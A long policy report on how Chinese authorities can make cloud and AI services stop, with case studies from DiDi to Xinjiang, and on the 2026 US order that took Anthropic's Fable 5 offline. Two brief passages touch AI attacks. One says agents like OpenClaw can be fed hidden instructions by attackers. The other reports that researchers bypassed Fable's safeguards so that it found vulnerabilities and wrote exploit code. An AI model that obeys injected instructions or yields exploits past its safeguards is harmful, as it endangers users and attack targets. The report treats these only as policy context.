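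Emergency measures are subject to some political and administrative oversight. Governments must file their emergency orders with the standing committee of the people's congress at the same level, and report to it afterwards. Anyone may complain about officials who neglect their emergency duties or perform them badly, and a higher authority can order a correction. But courts and review bodies may suspend proceedings under Article 13 of the Emergency Response Law if the emergency prevents them from working normally.

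When the State Council proposed revising the law in December 2021, it acknowledged in its official explanation that the rules protecting companies and individuals were not clear enough and that their rights were easily violated in practice. The revised law provides for fair compensation for requisitioned property, but has no equally specific provision for compensating a company whose business the government suspends.

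A company that wins its case will probably do so long after its customers have lost the service. The customers have even less protection, because the emergency provisions do not require officials to consult the hospitals or banks that depend on a service before ordering its provider to stop.

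## The state's leverage beyond the statutes

When officials ask a Chinese company to stop a service, the company must weigh more than its legal duty to comply. The state may own the company, have a seat on its board, decide on its next licence or control many of its customers. These ties could give officials leverage in some cases where their legal powers fall short, especially when a service has broken no rule. They mainly make the company more likely to obey, and do much less to help the hospitals and banks that would lose the service.

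### State ownership and Tianyi Cloud

Tianyi Cloud is the cloud business of China Telecom, one of the three state-owned telecoms groups. BTW Media dates its operating company to July 2021 and describes it as a third-level subsidiary of the state parent. Other central state companies, including China Electronics, also invested in it, according to Architects' Tech Alliance's *What Is the “National Cloud”, How It Is Built*. Trivium China's *A cloud over the state* (2022) reported that a group of state enterprises led by China Telecom launched a national state-owned cloud service in July 2022. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees the central government's companies, backed the project. By 2024 China Telecom's chairman was calling Tianyi the "national cloud" at an event SASAC co-hosted, according to the newspaper 福建日报 (Fujian Daily).

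Officials who wanted Tianyi to switch off a faulty service could approach it through MIIT, its regulator, or through SASAC. The Communist Party's personnel department also chooses the heads of the largest central state companies, including China Telecom, so a chairman who refused would risk their career. The chairman's statement in China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) mentions the company's duties to build national strength in cyberspace and safeguard network security before it discusses revenue. A company run this way would probably not ask which article of the Cybersecurity Law authorized a request.

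Even with the chairman's agreement, the withdrawal would not be simple. BTW Media notes that one China Telecom company may sign a customer's contract while another operates the servers, so an instruction would have to reach the right company. Tianyi's customers may also need months to move. On 3 February 2026, Tianyi announced that it would retire an AI computing product called Yunxiao and gave existing customers until 25 August to back up their data and leave. That is slightly longer than the six months' notice that the 2019 cloud assessment measures require when an assessed platform closes. Customers can lose material even with time to move, because Tianyi's standard migration tool copies only the latest version of each stored file.

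Ownership also gives the state a reason to hesitate before closing a cloud provider. China Telecom's cloud revenue was RMB 61.8 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly a quarter of the company's total. Its Tianyi cloud ranked first in the 2023 market for cloud services to state-owned firms, according to a consultancy's figures in Tianyi Cloud's *天翼云问鼎2023年中国央国企云“IaaS PaaS”市场!* (2024). If officials closed Tianyi, the state would lose as the owner of both the cloud and many of its customers. But SASAC could tell another state carrier to take in the stranded customers, which would be harder to arrange between private rivals. This may be the most useful feature of state ownership in an emergency, provided the other carrier has spare capacity.

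### Special management shares

The state sometimes holds a special management share, or "golden share", in private companies. The stake is usually about 1%, but Egypt Independent says it carries decisive votes or vetoes over certain business decisions or, in internet companies, over content.

On 4 January 2023, an entity under the CAC's investment fund acquired 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology, a subsidiary of Alibaba. The subsidiary also appointed a new director. People involved told reporters that the CAC wanted tighter control over content on Alibaba's video site Youku and its web browser, according to the NZ Herald. A similar 1% stake in a ByteDance unit came with one of three board seats. Asia Fund Managers reported that the CAC's fund has other state investors, including China Mobile, which competes with Alibaba in cloud services.

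A director with such a seat could learn of a problem early and press managers to suspend a service before any agency wrote an order. However, the Alibaba stake is in an entertainment business, and a director there has no authority over Alibaba Cloud. Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* put the entertainment and culture arm at around 4% of Alibaba's revenue. Sayari (2026), a company that analyses corporate records, found that the government had focused mainly on media and content, although it could extend the system to other industries. The shares are therefore more relevant to a public chatbot, which produces content, than to a bank's cloud.

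### Party committees

The Company Law requires companies to let Communist Party organisations operate inside them. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them, and the same person often leads both. Ou Li, for instance, was chairman and Party secretary of China Hualu, a state-owned electronics group. In 2021, Ou wrote that data security should be on the Party committee's agenda, according to the South China Morning Post.

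At a company like Hualu, a request to stop a service could reach the person who runs the business through the Party. The company would then have no administrative decision to challenge in court. The Party committee would also give managers political cover for a costly shutdown, because the decision would no longer be theirs alone.

A private company's Party committee has no comparable formal role in management. If its members include senior executives, a request through the committee would reach much the same people as a supervisory interview. There is little public evidence of a Party committee getting a private cloud or AI service stopped, so its importance in an emergency is mostly inferred.

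### Licences and filings

Chinese technology companies regularly have to apply to the government or file with it, and officials can use this as leverage by delaying an answer. A cloud provider needs a telecoms licence and, for official customers, a current security approval. A chatbot provider has to file its algorithm, and a company may also need permission to sell shares.

In 2020, the Chinese authorities used their power over approvals to block the stock market listing of Ant Group, the financial company that Jack Ma co-founded. Global Finance treats this as part of a crackdown that lasted about two years. The authorities put great pressure on Ant, but its payment service kept running throughout.

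The state could pressure a company to take a dangerous model offline by threatening to withhold approval for its next one. A company that expects to file another model in three months has good reason to comply. The threat would work sooner than the delay itself, since the dangerous model would keep running while the company waited for approval. A developer with no new product planned, or one in financial trouble, would have less to lose by arguing.

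### Customers and procurement

The state can also order a cloud provider's customers to leave, without acting against the provider itself. On 12 August 2021, the body that oversees companies owned by the city of Tianjin told those companies to move from outside clouds, including those of Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, to a government-run "state asset cloud". The body said it was following instructions from the State Council, according to a Reuters report in Euronews (2021). The companies could not sign or renew any outside cloud contract. They had to move within two months of an existing contract's expiry, and by 30 September 2022 at the latest. Frank Tang of the South China Morning Post reported that they also could not buy servers or build their own data centres.

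This resembles an order under Article 67 of the Cybersecurity Law to stop using a product, but the city gave its instructions as an owner, so it needed neither a failed security review nor a breach. A ministry could do the same with its hospitals or research institutes if it distrusted an AI model, and the supplier would have little to appeal against.

But when the order went out, the deadline was more than thirteen months away and the state cloud was still being set up. Tianjin could have set a shorter deadline in an emergency, but the companies would have had just as much software and data to move. The order also had limited reach. An analyst quoted in *China's Local State Cloud Platforms to Have Limited Market Impact* (Lai and Li, 2021) doubted that large central state firms would accept a local government's platform.

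State customers give private providers a strong commercial reason to keep officials content. SASAC has issued guidance on moving central state companies to the cloud. A 2023 article on Tianyi Cloud's website summarises the plan as one cloud for all of them, with further clouds for industries and individual firms. Trivium China's *State-owned cloud on the rise* (2022) reports that China Mobile's cloud revenue more than doubled in the first half of 2022, to RMB 23.4 billion, and that the company attributed the growth mainly to demand from state-owned enterprises. A private company that resisted a request to stop a service could lose this business to a state-owned competitor.

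### The personal risk to executives

In July 2022 the CAC fined DiDi's chairman and its president RMB 1 million each, on top of the company's penalty. RMB 1 million is also the maximum fine for individuals under the amended Cybersecurity Law. Officials can put pressure on executives without fining them. Regulators summoned Jack Ma the day before Ant's listing was halted, and Ma then stayed out of public view for almost three months.

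An executive who remembers these cases would quickly comply with a request to stop a service. But the fear they create could also make executives slow to act before anyone asks, because waiting for officials to request the shutdown lets them share the responsibility. Personal pressure therefore helps most once officials know about the danger, but it may delay their finding out.

### The Log4j suspension

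In December 2021, MIIT disciplined Alibaba Cloud, China's largest cloud provider, without interrupting its service. The dispute was over Log4j, a free program that records what other software is doing and was built into thousands of products. An Alibaba Cloud engineer found a flaw in it that let attackers run their own code on other people's machines, and on 24 November emailed the American foundation that maintains Log4j. The foundation released a fix on 10 December. The Chinese government later told the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, that Alibaba had informed MIIT on 13 December, 19 days after the email.

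On 22 December Chinese media reported that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing cyber threat information. The ministry would then decide whether to resume the partnership based on what the company had fixed, according to Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* (2021). *MIIT suspends Alibaba Cloud as cybersecurity partner* (Ma, 2021) cites sources close to the ministry who said the company had reported the flaw late and had not effectively supported the ministry's work on threats. Alibaba Cloud said it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve its compliance.

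It is not clear that Alibaba broke a rule. Regulations in force since September 2021 gave companies two days to report flaws in their own products but only "encouraged" them to report flaws in other people's, as the South China Morning Post pointed out. Log4j was not Alibaba's product, although Alibaba's own products may have contained it. MIIT did not have to settle the question because it was suspending a partnership, not imposing a statutory penalty. It published no statement about the decision. In July 2022 a Chinese embassy official told the Board, on the ministry's behalf, that Alibaba's work in finding and reporting the flaw was "worthy of recognition". The Board could not verify the reason for the suspension.

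Alibaba Cloud's customers kept their service, but the company lost the official recognition of its skill in handling threats that came with membership of the platform. According to South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug*, this might harm its business, but the losses were hard to determine. Alibaba owns the newspaper, which is a reason to treat its judgement with some caution.

The case is good evidence that a ministry can discipline a leading cloud company quickly and informally, and that the company will accept it in public. It is weak evidence about withdrawal, since MIIT did not ask Alibaba to stop anything. The suspension may have led cloud companies to tell the ministry about dangerous faults sooner, which would help in an emergency. But the Board worried that it would make researchers reluctant to warn the people who could fix a flaw. The ministry also hurt itself by pushing away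 the company whose engineer had found the problem.

### Putting more computing under state coordination

MIIT and the three state telecoms groups are building a national platform to link more than 7,000 data centres, with standard connections due by 2028. Some of these centres use only 20–30% of their capacity, according to BTW Media, and the platform is meant to sell the rest. China Telecom's Xirang system already does something similar on a smaller scale. It assigns work to the company's computers and to those of other owners, and supports more than 20 types of chip.

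A national platform could improve the state's ability to withdraw a service, because officials would know where spare servers were and could direct customers to them. Cloud customers have lacked this information. But having spare servers does not ensure that customers can switch to them, and BTW Media reports that mismatched chips and the distance to western data centres make workloads harder to move. If many services came to depend on one scheduling system, a fault in it could also affect all of them at once.

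A CAC draft of November 2025 would also have required the largest online platforms to keep personal data in data centres in China that met national security standards and had a Chinese citizen in charge. If a platform could not keep the data safe, the authorities could have made it use a qualifying outside centre (Geopolitechs, *China drafts rule requiring big tech to store personal data*).

On 7 August 2026 the CAC replaced this text with a broader draft, *大型个人信息处理者个人信息保护规定（征求意见稿）*. The new version covers organisations that handle the personal information of more than 10 million people and meet further criteria for importance. 张颖 (Zhang Ying) notes on the Chinese business site Huxiu that this includes companies that train AI models, whether or not they run a platform. Unlike the departments that designate CII, the CAC would publish the list of organisations covered. According to Reed Smith's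 *China proposes enhanced data protection rules for large-scale personal information handlers* (2026), the consultation closed on 7 September 2026. No final version appears to have followed by early December.

Article 15 of the August draft, the part most relevant to withdrawal, would require the managers of these data centres to promptly carry out the "relevant requirements" of the CAC, MIIT, the police and other departments that protect personal information. If a company refused to disconnect a leaking system, officials could go directly to the data centre. They would find it harder to use the article against a model that merely gave bad advice, because the article concerns the protection of personal information. The draft also could not create a general shutdown power by itself, because it is a departmental rule.

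### Close steering or bargaining

Scholars disagree about how much control these ties give the state. Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai describe China's economy as "party-state capitalism". In their account, the Party has extended its organisations and the state's shareholdings into private firms, and expects political loyalty from business owners even when this reduces growth. In the Egypt Independent report, the investor Brock Silvers similarly saw the golden shares as a way to keep control of technology companies while disturbing markets less. On this reading, a cloud company would stop a service when officials asked, so the gaps in the Cybersecurity Law would hardly matter.

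Sayari takes the milder view that Xi Jinping probably meant the early golden shares to encourage a symbiotic relationship between the Party and a growing industry. In its view, they became a tool of control later, as companies such as Alibaba and Tencent gained influence and data.

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes a much less steady relationship in *High Wire* (2024). Top leaders set broad goals but know little about what companies are doing beyond what regulators and the companies themselves tell them. While the leaders want growth, an agency gains little by confronting a successful firm, so enforcement is lax and problems build up. When the leaders signal displeasure, agencies rush to show their loyalty and enforce the rules harshly, until the damage to business confidence leads the leaders to ease off. If Zhang is right, the response to a dangerous AI service would depend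 partly on when the danger appeared. Officials might wait too long in a lax period and close far more than they needed to in a harsh one.

Older research explains why agencies may not act together. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied decisions about energy and found that ministries and provinces often had no authority over one another, so they had to bargain or refer the matter to someone senior to both. Later scholars have applied this idea of fragmented authority to many other fields. *Information about China will become less accessible* (2022) describes the same fragmentation in a cybersecurity review of the academic database CNKI, which set state organisations against each other. Tianjin's order is another example. It forced city-owned companies off outside clouds, which according to Lai and Li included the state carriers' own, so one part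 of the state was taking customers from another.

The state also depends on private companies for technical skill. A cloud vendor told Lai and Li that without outside suppliers the local state clouds would be "only a shell". In 2022 Tencent Cloud formed a unit to serve the state carriers and chose a former head of China Unicom's cloud business to lead it. That executive described the relationship as both partnership and competition, according to TechNode (2022). A hospital that moves from a private cloud to a state one may therefore still rely on some of the same engineers.

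Under both readings, a company would obey a clear demand from the top leadership. They differ over what happens before such a demand, where the evidence for bargaining is stronger. In the chest-scan example, the health authorities, the CAC and MIIT would first have to agree that the model was dangerous enough to stop. They would need the developer to tell them what had gone wrong and which functions they could safely turn off. A developer that wanted to keep its product running would have a strong incentive to understate the fault.

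## Cases in which Chinese authorities had services stopped

Chinese authorities have stopped or restricted digital products and services to protect data, prevent cheating and control unrest, and in one case apparently to retaliate against the United States. The six cases below are ordered roughly from the narrowest act, closing a service to new users, to the widest, cutting off a region's network. None of them required officials to withdraw a cloud platform or AI model that had begun to fail the people relying on it.

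### DiDi: closed to new users

On 2 July 2021, the CAC's Cybersecurity Review Office announced a review of the ride-hailing company DiDi, which had gone public in New York two days earlier. The brief notice, translated in DigiChina's *CAC Announces ‘Cybersecurity Review’ of Ride-Hailing Giant Didi, Just After Its IPO* (2021), cited national data security and required DiDi to stop registering new users during the review to keep the risks from growing.

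On 4 July the CAC ordered DiDi's app removed from app stores, this time because the company had unlawfully collected personal information. The CAC did not explain whether this second order was part of the review, according to *China launches cybersecurity review on Didi*, a note by the law firm CMS. The same day, DiDi promised to comply. The company said existing users and drivers would not be affected (Caixin 2021).

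Many people depended on DiDi. It had 90% of the market before the clampdown and 70% between March and August 2022, according to Caixin's *Didi Gets Green Light to Sign Up New Users* (2023). Its monthly ride orders fell by almost half between July 2021 and December 2022, according to transport ministry figures in South China Morning Post's *Didi Chuxing's main app returns to Apple, Android app stores in China*. Over the same period, ride orders rose by 63% at Meituan, a food delivery company that also offers rides, and by 103% at T3, a joint venture of three state-owned carmakers. COVID restrictions also reduced demand for rides, so the CAC's orders were not the only cause of DiDi's decline.

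Some passengers could have used DiDi's rivals, but the rivals could not have replaced it immediately. Even in December 2022, T3 and Meituan together handled 66 million orders, by one consultancy's estimate, compared with DiDi's 368 million. If officials had closed DiDi, many drivers could have moved to another app, but the other companies would have had to sign them up and handle several times their usual traffic.

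The CAC acted within days of DiDi's listing but took more than a year to finish. The rules allowed 45 days for a review, or up to three and a half months in a contested case, according to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022). The CAC fined DiDi RMB 8.026 billion (about 1.2 billion US dollars) on 21 July 2022. An unnamed CAC official then listed 16 violations, in answers translated in Webster's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (2022). They included taking almost 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums and collecting too much passenger data, including 107 million facial recognition records.

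DiDi could not register new users for another six months. It resumed registration on 16 January 2023 with the review office's approval (Ma, 2023, *Didi resumes registration of new users*). The main app returned to the app stores soon afterwards. At least eight others of the 26 apps that had become unavailable also reappeared, but DiDi's car-pooling app was still missing at that point.

The CAC official also said that DiDi's operations had posed serious risks to the security of national CII, and withheld the details on national security grounds. Yet the authorities let existing customers keep using the service throughout. They may have thought the danger came mainly from the foreign listing, in which case stopping new registrations would limit the amount of data at risk. They may also have been unwilling to leave so many passengers and drivers without a service.

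DiDi also shows that Chinese companies do not always do what officials ask. It reportedly went ahead with the listing after regulators asked it to wait, and the CAC official accused it of "feigning compliance" with supervisors' demands. Informal pressure did not work until the CAC backed it with public orders.

### Why observers thought DiDi was a CII operator

The CAC has never announced that DiDi runs CII. Observers inferred that it does because the review rules in force in July 2021 covered only purchases by CII operators. CMS concluded that DiDi was "in all probability" an operator. That August, Shen reported in *China sets out new rules to protect 'critical information infrastructure'* that many analysts had made the same argument. Designation was also plausible because DiDi's systems held mapping data and information about a very large number of users.

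The inference depends on the CAC having followed its own rules, and there are good reasons to doubt that it did. DiDi's share sale did not appear to involve any such purchase. On 10 July, eight days after announcing the review, the CAC proposed new rules that would cover foreign listings. This change would have been less urgent if the old rules had clearly applied to DiDi. DigiChina (2023) later found no obvious connection between the DiDi review and any of the triggers in force when it began.

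Official statements do not establish whether DiDi ran designated CII. At a press conference on the CII Regulations in August 2021, a deputy head of the CAC told investors that the rules were not meant to restrict overseas listings, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s top cybersecurity officials seek to calm investor concerns*. A later statement said that DiDi had endangered national CII, but a company can endanger other organisations' systems without running a designated one.

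DiDi may therefore have been designated, or the CAC may have gone beyond the published rules. The second possibility matters more for emergency withdrawal, because it would mean that the gaps in officials' legal powers constrain them less than the published rules suggest, at least when the CAC is determined to act and the company does not go to court. Other companies would also be unable to tell what might lead to an order against them.

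### The entrance examination: functions disabled by the hour

Millions of students take China's national university entrance examination, the *gaokao*, each June. During exam hours from 7 to 10 June 2025, the companies behind several leading chatbots disabled the function that lets users photograph a question and get an answer within seconds. *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025) named Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi. ByteDance also disabled the function in Doubao. Some of the chatbots could still recognise photos but refused to answer questions about them, according to *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (Mothership, 2025).

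The suspension happened again in 2026. On 29 May the state broadcaster CCTV reported that the main platforms would stay open but lock exam-related functions during each session. Everyday conversation would continue, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸高考6月7、8日舉行 多家AI平台涉及考試功能將「限時上鎖」* (2026). Some homework apps for schoolchildren would also restrict their answers.

Southern Metropolis Daily's *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？记者在考点实测！* (2026) describes how reporters tested the restriction on AI answers to photographed questions during the gaokao, outside an exam centre in Shenzhen on 7 June. At 8.30 am they sent Doubao a picture of a mock exam paper from an iPhone and a Huawei phone. On the iPhone, Doubao replied that the function was closed to keep the exam fair and would return after each session. On the Huawei phone, the upload failed with a message that the image was unacceptable. Once the exam had started, Yuanbao, Qwen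 and DeepSeek also refused to answer.

Doubao's two replies show a practical problem with withdrawing a function. Users who are told that a picture is unacceptable, rather than that the service is closed, will probably try another picture instead of looking for a substitute, which could waste time in a hospital.

The legal basis is unclear, because neither the government nor the companies appear to have published an order. The platforms acted in 2025 to meet regulators' demands, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *中, 대입시험 기간 AI 문제풀이 기능도 통제* (2026). In April 2026 the education ministry, the CAC, the MPS and other agencies met to plan exam security and promised to act against high-tech cheating. Before the 2026 exam, Doubao's customer service told reporters that it had not yet received a notice but that the photo function would be disabled, according to World Journal's *豆包、騰訊元寶…中國高考期間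 多家AI平台證實禁識圖答題* (2026). The companies evidently knew what officials wanted without a new order each time.

The restrictions caused most users little trouble, since people could wait a few hours, type their question or consult a textbook. They inconvenienced some university students in 2025, and office workers also complained in 2026. Some parents thought the restrictions excessive, because exam halls already had signal jammers and metal detectors. Xie Yongjiang, an internet law scholar, defended them, arguing that AI could greatly magnify any small gap in exam security.

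This is the best evidence in the group that Chinese AI companies can disable one function and leave the rest working, and that competing companies will do so at the same time. It is much weaker evidence about emergencies, because the companies knew the exam dates well in advance and had a year's experience by 2026. They also controlled the servers; someone running a downloaded open-weight model at home could have kept using it throughout the exam.

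### Micron: no new purchases

The CAC opened a review of the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023. Although Micron doesn't sell cloud or AI services, cloud companies depend on memory chips, and the case shows how officials remove a supplier from CII. Under the published procedure, an operator applies for a review of a particular product it wants to use for a particular purpose. The CAC's notice instead covered the products Micron sold in China and mentioned no operator's application, so DigiChina suspected the CAC had devised a new kind of review, as it had with DiDi.

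On 21 May, 51 days after opening the review, the CAC announced that operators should stop buying Micron products, as Fortune (2023) reported. The CAC claimed that the products had relatively serious security problems but did not describe them.

The decision applied to new purchases, so operators could keep the chips they had already installed. McKay (2023) noted that the CAC did not require a "rip and replace operation". Leaving the chips in place would be odd if they might let an attacker in at any moment, but it makes sense if the risk lay in future supply. The Chinese law professor Hong Yanqing pointed out that repeated changes to American export rules had made the chip supply less stable, and the review criteria include supply cuts for political reasons.

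Many analysts thought the CAC was mainly retaliating for American restrictions on China's chip industry. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, called the ban economic coercion with no basis in fact. If the motive was political, the decision is weak evidence of how quickly the CAC would remove a product that was actually dangerous.

The effects reached companies that may not have been CII operators. Micron reported in its *Form 8-K* (2023), filed on 16 June, that CII operators or government representatives had contacted several of its customers, including phone makers, about their future use of Micron's products. The company now thought that about half of its revenue from customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong was at risk, an amount equal to more than a tenth of its worldwide revenue. Since the list of operators is secret, a phone maker could not easily tell which of its customers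 had to avoid Micron, and might drop the chips to be safe.

Buyers had good substitutes for Micron's chips, and the ban benefited Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea as well as the Chinese chipmakers YMTC and CXMT. Micron's server business in China never recovered, and in October 2025 the company was planning to stop supplying data centres there, according to Reuters' *Micron to exit server chips business in China after ban* (2025). It would still sell to Chinese car and phone makers, and to two customers with large data centre operations abroad. A purchasing ban of this kind gives customers plenty of time to adjust because they can keep using their existing chips until the equipment wears out, but for the same reason it does not address a danger in equipment already running.

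### OpenClaw: restrictions on the user's side

In 2026 Chinese state bodies and banks reportedly restricted the use of OpenClaw, open-source software that turns an AI model into an agent. People install it on their own computers, where it can open files, use a browser and send messages for them. The reported reason for the restrictions was that an agent with that much access can leak data or delete something important, either by mistake or because an attacker has fed it hidden instructions.

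As with open-weight models, nobody can switch off every copy of the software centrally, so the restrictions had to apply to its users. Few offices are likely to have depended on the software because it was new, and staff could go back to doing the work themselves.

### The travel code: three years, then one night

During the pandemic, people in China used a phone service called the travel code to show where they had recently been. A research institute under MIIT ran it with the three state telecoms groups, using records from the mobile networks. Travellers had to show the code at stations, hotels and many other buildings, which made it one of the most widely used digital services in the country.

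The operators announced on 12 December 2022 that they would close the service, and did so at midnight. Nothing replaced it and it has not returned. Hardly anyone needed a substitute, because five days earlier the government had relaxed most checks on travel between regions. The country had depended on the code only because official rules required people to show it, whereas a hospital would still need someone to read its chest scans after a change of policy.

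The government took far longer to decide to end "zero-COVID", the policy behind the code. Under it, officials tried to stop every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. They continued for nearly three years, even after the more infectious Omicron variant made this much harder. Shanghai spent about two months under lockdown in the spring of 2022. The leadership reversed the policy only that December, shortly after protests in several cities, and infections then spread so fast that hospitals had little time to prepare.

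The leadership could have ended zero-COVID sooner, and engineers could shut down the travel code in a night. The decision took longer because top leaders had publicly staked their reputation on the policy, and officials below them had little to gain by recommending a change. Leaders would probably be less attached to a private company's medical AI model. But if they had promoted a national AI platform as a success, the same reluctance could delay its withdrawal.

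### Xinjiang: the whole network

On 5 July 2009, deadly riots broke out in Ürümqi, the capital of the Xinjiang region in China's far west. The authorities responded by cutting off internet access for the region's more than 20 million people and blocking text messages and international calls. The Cybersecurity Law, which now lets the State Council restrict a region's communications, did not exist yet.

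The cut took effect almost at once, and full access returned only on 14 May 2010, some ten months later. Until then, people could use only a limited number of local websites and, from the end of 2009, a few state news sites. Businesses lost touch with customers and suppliers elsewhere, and some people travelled to the neighbouring province of Gansu to get online.

The authorities accepted this damage because they saw the network as a means of organising unrest. That is very different from withdrawing a faulty service to protect its users. The damage would be greater today, because few hospitals or banks ran their systems on an outside company's cloud in 2009.

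### The cases compared

| Case | What stopped | Who acted | Speed | Fallback | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiDi, 2021–2023 | New registrations and app downloads | CAC | Two days after the listing for registrations, four for downloads | Rival apps, much smaller | January 2023 |
| Entrance exam, 2025 and 2026 | Answers to questions in photographs | AI companies, at regulators' demand | Planned in advance | Typed questions, books, waiting | After each exam session |
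| Micron, 2023 | New purchases by CII operators | CAC | 51 days from opening the review | South Korean and Chinese chips | Server business had not recovered by October 2025 |
| OpenClaw, 2026 | Use in state bodies and banks | State bodies and banks | Not known | Manual work | Not known |
| Travel code, 2022 | The whole service | MIIT's institute and state telecoms groups | One day after the announcement | None needed | Never |
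| Xinjiang, 2009–2010 | Internet access, texts and international calls | Authorities in China | Almost at once | A few local websites | May 2010 |

Xinjiang is the only one of the six cases in which people lost a service they depended on heavily and had no adequate alternative. People also depended heavily on DiDi, but its existing customers kept the service. They depended on the travel code only until the rules changed. Micron's customers had other suppliers, and the AI companies disabled a function that most people could do without for a few hours.

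Officials showed the same restraint when they disciplined Ant Group and Alibaba Cloud, whose customers kept their services. This may be sensible regulation, but it means none of these cases shows officials managing the withdrawal of a service that users depended on.

### When too much depends on a supplier

The closest thing to an example of officials holding back is China's treatment of other American chipmakers. Days after the Micron ban in May 2023, Weerasekara and Lin (2023) reported that analysts saw Micron as an easy target because Samsung and SK Hynix could replace it. Restrictions on Intel or Qualcomm would hurt China much more, since Chinese factories use their technology in phones and other exports. Ja Ian Chong, a political scientist in Singapore, said Beijing was "quite careful to limit costs to itself".

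Events since then fit that view fairly well. By October 2025, Chinese authorities and an industry group had accused both Intel and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, of posing security risks. Reuters reported that no regulatory action had followed, whereas Micron's review had ended in a ban within two months. The analysts had linked restraint to dependence before most of this happened, so they did not just fit their explanation to the events afterwards.

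The Chinese government seems to have accepted moderate disruption where substitutes existed and avoided greater disruption where they did not. An analyst at the research firm Canalys expected the Micron ban to hit cloud companies and data centres particularly hard, because their hardware needs high-end memory. There are other possible explanations for the government's restraint toward Intel and Nvidia. It may have held back to help trade talks with the United States, or it may have had less evidence against the two companies than it suggested.

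If that is right, officials would hesitate most when emergency withdrawal is hardest, as with a dominant cloud provider or a model built into many critical systems. A tested fallback might remove this hesitation, but more legal power would not.

### Cases that nobody hears about

Six cases are too few to show how Chinese officials usually behave, and they were not randomly selected. DiDi and Micron attracted attention because foreign investors and governments cared about them. If an official phones a company and it quietly switches off a service, there may be no announcement. The CAC did not even announce the outcomes of two reviews it had publicly opened shortly after it opened DiDi's. The companies said only that they had fixed unspecified security problems.

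It is even harder to find cases in which officials considered stopping a service and decided against it, since neither the agency nor the company has a reason to publicise them. The known cases therefore probably make the authorities seem readier to act than they are. They may also give too poor an impression of how the authorities handle small technical withdrawals, because the press has little reason to report a withdrawal that harms nobody.

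The exam suspensions show that rival AI companies can disable the same function at the same time, and the Xinjiang case shows that the authorities will accept severe disruption when they believe public order is at stake. But Chinese cases alone cannot show that withdrawing a service is easier in China than elsewhere. That would require comparing them with cases from Europe or the United States in which the services were similarly embedded, had similar faults and also lacked a fallback.

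## What Western supervisors can order

In June 2026 the US government made an American company take its two newest AI models offline within hours, although no statute expressly lets officials order this. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal journal Lawfare, calls what followed a de facto licensing system for AI models. In October the administration had still not released the framework behind this system, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. The EU, Britain and Australia have set out more of their powers in published law.

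### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, even its own employees, access to Fable 5 and one other model. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers, whom the letter did not restrict. It announced this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and kept its other models running.

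Most customers could still use another model. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian news report, new sessions in Anthropic's own products ran on a different model, usually the older Opus 4.8. Sessions already using Fable ended with an error. Requests from other companies' software failed until someone switched the software to a different model. A British minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the pause had also affected customers in Britain, and British regulators had no part in the decision.

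Legion, a small company that makes software for litigators and employs engineers in Canada, described the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion was suing, so it had reason to describe the harm in strong terms. Fable had been on sale for three days, so few customers can have built much on it that they could not undo. The withdrawal is good evidence of how fast a company can switch off a hosted model, but much weaker evidence of what happens when hospitals or banks have relied on one for years.

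### A disputed danger

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He also said the technique could make a cyber weapon work.

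Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to keep that ability from attackers. However, this comparison comes from the company whose product was withdrawn, and the government did not publish its own assessment. Six days after the order, members of Congress from both parties wrote to demand an explanation (Duncan, *Washington Post*, 2026).

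### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation a new rule would need. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. An ordinary licence application would have involved the State, Defense and Energy departments.

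Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. Congress has allowed interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Export rules also let Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person worldwide.

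It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. The rules on foreigners inside the United States cover the "release" of technology, but someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument Commerce would probably make, that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions and training another model on the answers. It responds that engineers can also, with difficulty, recover source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the program as a release.

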